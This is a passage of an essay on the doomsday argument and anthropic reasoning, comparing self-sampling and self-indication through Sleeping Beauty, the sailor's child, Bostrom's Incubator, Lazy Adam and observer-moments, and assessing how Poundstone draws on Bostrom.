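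Self-indication has other unwelcome implications. Adelstein accepts that it gives us strong reason to believe that every possible person exists, but replies that several independent views of reality, such as the philosopher David Lewis's theory that all possible worlds are real, imply the same thing. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that self-indication also leads to a doomsday argument. Since we see no aliens, something must stop most planets from producing a civilization that spreads through space. More civilizations reach our stage if this obstacle comes after it than if it comes before, so self-indication favors an obstacle still ahead of us. Adelstein grants the reasoning but doubts that it makes doom likely, partly because self-indication also favors an infinite universe, where the number of observers is the same wherever the obstacle falls.

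### Sleeping Beauty and the Sailor's Child

Poundstone's book also discusses two puzzles that test self-indication on a smaller scale. In the first, researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday, and put her back to sleep. If a fair coin lands tails, they also give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes and doesn't know the day, what probability should she give to the coin having landed heads?

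"Halfers" answer one half, because she already knew that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. If you treat each awakening as a separate observer, thirders are applying self-indication and halfers are rejecting it.

If someone then tells Beauty that it is Monday, a thirder raises the probability of heads to one half. A halfer has to raise it to two thirds, even though Beauty is now just predicting a fair coin. The halfer's change is a small version of the doomsday shift, since Beauty learns that she is early and concludes that there will probably be no later awakening. Dieks says that halfers are wrong, but that their view should lead them to agree that doom is imminent.

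The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, offers a version without drugs or memory loss. A sailor visits two ports, and a woman in each wants a child with him. He tosses a coin, and if it lands tails he will have a child with each of them. If it lands heads, he will have only one, with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he hasn't read. You are his child, and you know all this except which city comes first. Your mother was certain to have a child with him on tails but had only a one in two chance on heads, so the probability of heads is one third. If you then find your city listed first in the guide, you know you would have been born either way, and the probability of heads returns to one half.

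Neal prefers to do without both self-sampling and self-indication. He recommends conditioning on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists. Such a person is about twice as likely to exist if there are two children or two awakenings rather than one. This method doesn't require a reference class, and its results match those of self-sampling and self-indication together unless the universe is so large that it probably contains your exact duplicate. Neal also sides with the presumptuous philosopher when two theories differ in how densely observers are spread, the version that Bostrom and Ćirković thought made the philosopher look foolish. When the theories differ in the size of the universe, Neal thinks the example is too fantastic to support a clear conclusion.

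The one-third answers are convincing, but they are weaker evidence for self-indication than they look. Neal shows that if Beauty's reference class includes everyone else's awakenings as well as her own, self-sampling alone gives a probability very close to one third. The same is true of the sailor's child, because in a world full of other people, you are about twice as likely to be one of his children if he has two. Bostrom accepts the equivalent point about extinction. If we knew that there were a million civilizations of 200 billion people and a million of 200 trillion, self-sampling alone would leave our estimate of humanity's prospects unchanged.

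## Who counts as one of us, and does Bostrom's answer dissolve the argument?

Sleeping Beauty and the sailor's child showed that self-sampling can give different answers depending on who else is in your reference class. The doomsday argument has the same problem. So far the class has been all humans, past, present and future, but nothing in the argument justifies that choice or settles who counts as human. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* (2011), quotes Bostrom's admission to Korb and Oliver that the problem was "still unsolved" and a serious one for anyone defending the argument.

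### Different classes, different dates

The reference class has no clear beginning, because species shade into one another. One question in the post is whether we should also count Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo erectus*. Nobody knows how many of them there were, but if they added 50 billion births to our 100 billion, Poundstone's even-odds point would move from 760 years to about 1,150. If the class is all intelligent observers anywhere, we can't do the calculation, because we have no idea how many aliens were born before us.

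Narrowing the class makes a bigger difference. Bostrom's example, in *The Doomsday Argument*, is the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. He assumes such people will exist for exactly as long as humans do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 billion people have known this so far and that half of everyone born from now on will learn it. By Gott's rule, there are even odds that at most 2 billion more people will ever know it. That would mean at most 4 billion more births, which would take about 31 years.

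The Carter–Leslie version has the same problem, even though it uses priors. Suppose you think there is a 25 percent chance that humanity will end by 2100, after another 10 billion births, and that otherwise there will be another trillion births. If your reference class is all humans, the two totals are 110 billion and 1,100 billion, and the probability of the early end rises to 77 percent. If your class is the people who know about Crick and Watson, the totals are 7 billion and 502 billion, and the same prior and facts give a probability of 96 percent.

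Leslie thought we could choose the reference class to suit the question. If you want to know how long there will be two-armed humans, you count only those, and if you also care about descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence, you count them too. He conceded that a very narrow class could give frightening results, but thought suitable priors would correct for this. Bostrom replies that your prior should reflect the evidence about actual dangers, and you can't adjust it to repair a badly chosen class. He also considers a haemophiliac who wonders whether gene therapy will eliminate her condition long before humanity ends. It would be strange for her to think this especially likely just because she would then be less early among all haemophiliacs.

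The choice of class also affects what "doom" means, because the argument can predict only that the class will end. If the class is people who have understood the doomsday argument, it may end because people lose interest in the argument. If it is humans in roughly their present form, it may end because we turn into "posthumans", descendants so altered by evolution or technology that they no longer belong. Bostrom lists this as one conclusion that someone who accepts the argument could draw instead of extinction. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, but adds that defenders often take the class to be something like all intelligent creatures, so they have to conclude that any descendants we have probably won't be intelligent.

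Leslie replied that the next few centuries would be heavily populated if nothing went wrong, and that machines were unlikely to take over human thought in that time. He concluded that the warning would apply to people like us whatever we decided about the distant future. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that many people who had thought seriously about such machines expected them before 2050.

### Why Bostrom keeps self-sampling

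In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom explains why he keeps self-sampling, even though giving it up altogether would be simplest. He imagines a world that is empty except for a machine called the Incubator, which tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one room with a black-bearded man inside. On heads, it creates that room and a second one with a white-bearded man inside. The rooms are dark, so neither man can see his own beard, but anyone in a room knows the setup. You are one of these men. The lights come on and you see that your beard is black. How confident should you now be that the coin landed tails?

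A black beard must be some evidence for tails, because a white beard would have made you certain of heads, and if one of the two things you might see would raise your confidence in heads, the other has to lower it. So you can't coherently say 50 percent both before and after you see your beard, even though the coin was fair. Under self-sampling, the chance of having a black beard is 1 if the coin landed tails and one half if it landed heads, so the probability of tails rises from one half to two thirds. This is a small doomsday shift, because the black-bearded man exists either way and the other man exists only if the population is larger. Self-indication also avoids the incoherence, by starting the probability of tails at one third and raising it to one half, but Bostrom has ruled that out because of the presumptuous philosopher.

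He also thinks cosmologists need self-sampling. In a big enough universe, somebody makes every possible observation, even if only "freak observers" whose brains form by chance and who are deluded about what they see. We measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If the true figure were 3.1, a few freak observers would still see 2.7. So our measurement counts as evidence against 3.1 only if we assume we are probably not freak observers.

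The Incubator also shows why the reference class matters. If a rock takes the white-bearded man's place, your black beard is no longer evidence about the coin, because you could never have found yourself being the rock. The probability of tails stays at 50 percent. So your answer depends on whether the thing in the other room belongs to your reference class, even though you know that you aren't it. Rocks and armchairs are easy to exclude, but Bostrom is less sure about a gifted chimpanzee, a Neanderthal or a superintelligent computer.

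### Lazy Adam

Self-sampling has much stranger results if your reference class includes everyone who will ever live. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) imagines that Adam and Eve are the first two humans and know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child, by some foolproof method, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Adam then rests and waits, expecting the deer to come.

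Suppose the chance of such a deer is one in 10,000, and a child would bring the total number of people to 2 billion. If the deer comes, Adam and Eve are the only people who ever live, so they were certain to be among the first two. If it doesn't, their chance of being among the first two was one in a billion. Being among the first two therefore favors the deer by a billion to one, which outweighs the prior odds of about 10,000 to 1 against it. Adam should be about 99.999 percent sure that the deer will come.

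Bostrom denies that this gives Adam psychic powers. We know that we aren't among the first two humans, so we should think that if Adam had tried this, no deer would have come. Adam can follow our reasoning but can't use it, because he doesn't know that anyone will come after him. He would be rational but wrong, like the Cro-Magnon who predicts an early end. Still, Adam may know everything there is to know about deer, and it seems foolish for him to ignore that knowledge. Bostrom calls the advice "deeply counterintuitive" and thinks that is reason enough to look for a better theory.

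Leslie objects to a companion case, in which Eve concludes that she almost certainly won't get pregnant. He thinks the reasoning works smoothly only if the future is already settled. But as Bostrom says, we can stipulate that Eve lives in a deterministic world, and the conclusion seems no better there.

In another of Bostrom's cases, which we might one day be able to try ourselves, a world government in the year 2100 expects a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90 percent chance of happening. It resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans many times over. Under self-sampling with the widest reference class, it can then be confident that the bursts won't happen. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, had already suggested that a class containing all observers might be too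 broad.

### From observers to observer-moments

Bostrom's solution, in *Observation Selection Theory*, is to sample observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's life, instead of whole persons. Under what he calls the strong self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, suppose the only person who ever exists spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and his memory is too poor to keep track. Two thirds of his moments are in Room 1, so at any moment he should be two-thirds confident of being there.

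This alone doesn't weaken the doomsday argument. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, another forum post, argues that it is much sharper if you sample random observations instead of random observers. Bostrom benefits because your reference class can now change from one moment to the next, as your knowledge changes.

Suppose each man in the Incubator spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, and each hour counts as one moment. On tails there are two moments, and in one of them a man knows that his beard is black. On heads there are four, and again a man knows this in only one. If all the moments are in the same class, the odds are 2 to 1 for tails, as before. But suppose that once you know your beard is black, your class includes only moments in which a man knows that his own beard is black. Then everyone in your class has a black beard whichever way the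 coin landed, so the likelihood is 1 on both heads and tails, and the probability of tails stays at 50 percent.

Bostrom had earlier called this answer incoherent. In the dark, you should still think that *if* your beard is black, the probability of tails is two thirds. He now argues that you don't have to adopt that figure when the lights come on. You have learned that your beard is black, but you have also stopped being someone who doesn't know, so your new evidence isn't just your old evidence with one fact added.

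I find this hard to accept without… 

a guarantee against bookmakers, a gambler might say, and he would have a point. In the dark, a bookmaker offers you 34 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, with all money returned if your beard turns out to be white. You think the ticket is worth 33 cents, so you sell. The lights come on, your beard is black, and you now think that the same ticket is worth 50 cents, so you happily buy it back for 49. You have lost 15 cents however the coin landed. Bostrom can answer that the two trades rest on different evidence, but the money all comes from the same man.

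If you accept the step, the doomsday shift disappears too. Tyrrell McAllister, commenting on *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument*, explains that seeing your number in an Incubator case corresponds to learning your birth rank. Suppose your class contains only moments in which someone knows that their rank is about 100 billion. Such moments will exist whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people ever live, and everyone in the class has your evidence in both cases. So a prior of 5 percent for the smaller total stays at 5 percent. Self-indication gives the same result, but using this narrow class doesn't make large populations more probable, so you don't have to agree with the presumptuous philosopher.

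Bostrom's general formula, the Observation Equation, works with any reference class. In its simplified form, the probability of a possible world w, given your evidence, is proportional to P(w) × E(w)/R(w). P(w) is the prior probability of that world, R(w) is the number of moments in it that belong to your reference class, and E(w) is the number of those moments that share your evidence.

A class less narrow than the one in the last example can still make a difference. Suppose the first 400 billion of the 200 trillion people would be much like us, and the rest would be posthumans outside your class. The larger total then has only twice as many members of your class as the smaller one. The odds shift toward the smaller total by a factor of 2 instead of 1,000, so its probability rises from 5 percent to just under 10 percent instead of 98 percent.

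### Is the class made to fit?

Bostrom can seem to have chosen the class to get the answer he wanted, and he openly rejects the widest class because it leads to conclusions like Lazy Adam's. The class that removed the shift also poses a more specific problem, because it contained only people with the same evidence. If we always used such a class, we would lose the cosmology that self-sampling was supposed to save.

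Bostrom shows this with three rooms, each holding one man, and two equally plausible theories. On the first theory, two of the men have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. Each man can see his own beard, and yours is black. This should favor the first theory by 2 to 1. But if your class contains only black-bearded men, you were certain to have a black beard on either theory, so you learn nothing. By the same reasoning, measuring the background radiation at 2.7 degrees would tell us nothing about its true temperature. So Bostrom has to include white-bearded men in your class here but exclude them in the Incubator.

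He suggests that one way to justify the difference is to follow the rule you expect to give the right answer to the largest fraction of the people who use it. All three men in the rooms face the same problem. In the Incubator, a man who sees that his beard is white can deduce that the coin landed heads, so he has no problem left to solve and arguably isn't using the rule. Likewise, the 150-trillionth human would know that humanity hadn't ended at 200 billion. The idea is promising, but Bostrom admits that it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule. Working out what fraction of them will be right also requires probabilities, which the rule was meant to supply.

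Bostrom's main reply is that a theory can limit the choice of reference class without settling it. He expects reference classes to be like priors, where some are unreasonable but sensible people can still start from different ones. His treatment of Sleeping Beauty shows how the probability of heads can depend on the class. If she is the only person who ever exists, the probability is one half when her class contains only awakenings she can't tell apart, and two fifths in his model when it contains all her moments. It approaches one third when the class includes a great many other people, as Neal also found.

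In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom uses this freedom to judge arguments. He counts an argument as scientifically solid if it works with any class a reasonable person could choose. The case against our being freak observers easily meets this standard, because the class only has to include moments very slightly different from our own. The doomsday argument needs a class that includes people in the far future, who may have different beliefs and interests and perhaps minds that run on different hardware. Bostrom says we are under "no rational obligation" to use such a class. But he thinks the argument has more force against a future with huge numbers of people very similar to us, since a less inclusive class is enough for that.

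When Bostrom says that the doomsday argument "ultimately fails", he means that anyone who prefers a narrower class doesn't have to accept it. He hasn't shown that its conclusion is false. Someone who is willing to accept Lazy Adam's reasoning can keep the widest class and the doomsday shift, and Bostrom says he has no further argument to change their mind. This result is weaker than the one self-indication would give, but it means that defenders of the argument have to explain why posthumans should be in our class. Bostrom suspects that there may still be "deep enigmas" hidden in the reference class.

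### What Poundstone takes from Bostrom

On page 158, Poundstone quotes Bostrom's remark that the argument "does not fail for any trivial reason". The remark comes from the closing pages of *Anthropic Bias*, shortly after Bostrom says that nobody is obliged to accept the argument. Poundstone then jokes that the debate has lasted because controversies get published "while consensus trivialities perish". The passage fits his rejection of the twelve common refutations, but we can't tell from it what he thinks of Bostrom's own, less trivial objection.

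On page 273, Poundstone gives the other half of Bostrom's verdict, which is that long-term survival has a probability of about three in four and no doomsday shift is justified. The first claim depends on the second, because a shift of 1,000 to 1 would raise Bostrom's one in four chance of failure to 99.7 percent. Gott's rule gives long-term survival a much lower probability, one in 2,000 if it means a total of 200 trillion people. Poundstone can report both estimates, but he can't hold both as his own forecast, and the passage doesn't show him choosing Bostrom's.

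In his FAQ, Poundstone treats the 760 years as the time by which extinction is as likely as not, but in the book he is less definite about what would end. He writes there that the singularity, in its original sense of an event beyond which human affairs could not continue, "could be another name for doomsday". In the closing passage he sees in the distance "a singularity, a boundary of the reference class", and the end of the world "as we know it".

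This suggests that he knows the class could end without everyone dying. In that case, there would be an even chance of a transition within 760 years, and our descendants might go on for millions of years after it. But the passage is a literary flourish and doesn't make clear whether he expects successors or extinction. It also doesn't show that he accepts Bostrom's observer-moments. If he did, and limited his class to people who know they have roughly the same birth rank, that rank would no longer be a reason to expect 760 years.
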